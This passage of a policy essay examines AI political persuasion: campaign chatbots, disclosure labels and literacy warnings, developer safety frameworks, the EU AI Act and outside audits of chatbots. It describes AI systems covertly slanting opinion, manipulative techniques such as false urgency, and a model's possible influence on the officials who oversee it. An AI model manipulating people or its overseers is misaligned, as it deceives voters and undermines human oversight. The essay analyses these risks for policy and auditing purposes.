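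A campaign's chatbot is a less promising way for voters to learn. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Deseret News that it is as much a tool for voters as for the campaign, since voters can text back at any time. But a chatbot that draws only on a candidate's own material will describe her plan for schools and leave out its cost unless she has stated it. Voters would need to question both candidates' chatbots and probably consult an independent source as well.

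The gain for small groups may also shrink as everyone adopts the technology. If a council receives 5,000 well-written submissions instead of 50, good writing no longer shows that someone cared enough to spend an evening on it. Officials might then give more weight to actions that are harder to automate, such as attending a meeting, which would favour people with free evenings. Adoption is also uneven. Javaid's sources said Republican campaigns were taking up AI faster than Democratic ones.

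### Labels and warnings

The simplest safeguard is to tell readers that a machine wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect, though more than nine in ten people believed them.

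This makes sense if people are responding to the information, because a label gives them no reason to think the information is wrong. Labels still help people know whom they are talking to, which is valuable in itself, and a campaign that must disclose its chatbot can't pass it off as a neighbour. The experiment used a single message, so disclosure might still matter more to someone who has spent weeks confiding in a supposed friend.

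A warning about the model's purpose seems to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some participants saw a short notice that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced belief change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8 to 59.5). Applied to an 8-point effect, that leaves

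8 × (1 − 0.481) ≈ 4.2 points.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general, so they don't seem to have become suspicious of everything.

Half the effect remains, however, and voters in the election experiments of Lin and colleagues changed their views even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. People may also stop noticing warnings they see often, as they have with cookie notices. Finally, a warning only helps if it is displayed, and someone operating a fake journalist persona won't display one.

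A warning that makes people resist an argument helps them only if the argument is misleading. A warning that halved the effect of accurate vaccine information would do harm. An experiment could show the same warning before honest and dishonest arguments to test whether it weakens the dishonest ones more, as a useful warning would.

Longer training might teach people to tell the two apart. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) explores teaching people about language models by having them play the part of one in training. Software could also highlight suspicious passages, but current bias detectors flag too much careful writing for ordinary readers to depend on them.

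### What developers have committed to

Developers could also train their models to refuse, but they rarely do so for ordinary political argument. In an August 2025 experiment described in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four models argued the assigned side on immigration or the minimum wage in every conversation. Blanket refusal would be a poor rule because it would also keep a student from getting both sides of a debate. Instructions to be accurate are more selective, and they weakened the case for conspiracy theories, but the company or campaign running the model has to choose to use them.

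The larger companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, covered persuasion alongside abilities such as hacking, and OpenAI used it to rate GPT-4o a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

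The revised framework reserves its tracked categories for severe harms that are immediate or irreversible, where severe means thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual changes in public opinion fit these criteria poorly, which is a reasonable argument for dealing with them elsewhere. But this means a persuasive new model no longer triggers the framework's safeguards before release. OpenAI's reports from February, June, August and October 2026 show that the alternative mostly addresses misuse after it has begun. The Iranian articles, for example, had been appearing since July 2025.

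In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the threshold.

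Akbulut and colleagues describe the experiments behind that assessment in more detail than the model's original documentation. The experiments measure how far one conversation changes a person's beliefs and choices, while the threshold depends on harm across a population. To infer that harm from the experiments, Google has to estimate how many people would have such conversations, who would run the model and how long the effects would last. Field evidence suggests that these quantities vary far more than the persuasive effect.

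### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act is broader than these voluntary commitments in one respect, because it applies to whoever uses a manipulative system as well as to its developer. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold:

1. The system aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
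2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A related rule bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

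The ban therefore does not cover ordinary persuasion, including political persuasion, and a chatbot that wins votes with accurate arguments does not break it. The Act separately classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the duties for such systems are not yet in force. Its transparency rules require disclosure when AI has generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An editor who in good faith accepted an article from an invented journalist might well qualify for this exception.

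The requirement of significant harm prevents the law from banning every exaggerated advert, but it works poorly for effects that are small and widespread. If a shopping assistant used false urgency to make each of 20 million customers spend an extra €3, the total would be €60 million, but no single customer would have lost enough to complain about. In an election, a covert slant that changed one vote in a hundred could decide the result, even though no voter could point to an injury.

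Lawyers could argue that the Act covers cumulative harm. It applies to harm to groups as well as individuals, and its preamble, in discussing the exploitation of vulnerable people, mentions harms that accumulate over time. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat scale and cumulative effects as relevant. Even so, a regulator would have to prove that the system impaired people's decisions and that those decisions caused the harm. If the effects were as small as those in the eight-week experiment, even a study of several thousand people might not detect them.

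Researchers also can't justify causing participants real harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so their study measured outcomes well short of "significant harm". They also had reason to study small harms in their own right, since these can add up to large ones across a society. A company could test for manipulative techniques before release without harming anyone, but in their study the frequency of these techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. A regulator that relied on counting techniques could therefore penalise a model that manipulates ineffectively while passing a more effective one.

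The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help developers show they comply with the Act, comes closer to addressing the problem of scale. For the most capable models, signatories must assess and reduce four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code's description of manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. A developer following the code would have to consider both a small effect on millions of people and a model's influence on the officials who oversee it.

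The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A company that rejects the code still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. But these duties fall on developers, so they do little about a campaign vendor that adapts someone else's model or a foreign operator that hides behind a private network.

Enforcement will depend on whether regulators can detect a slant from outside the company. Badouard reports that French and European regulators are recruiting specialists in computing and data analysis to develop new ways to audit chatbots. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same thousand questions every month and detect a slight shift towards one party that no single user would notice. A bias that appears only after months of personal conversation would be much harder to find, because the auditor would need realistic users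 with long histories or access to the company's records.
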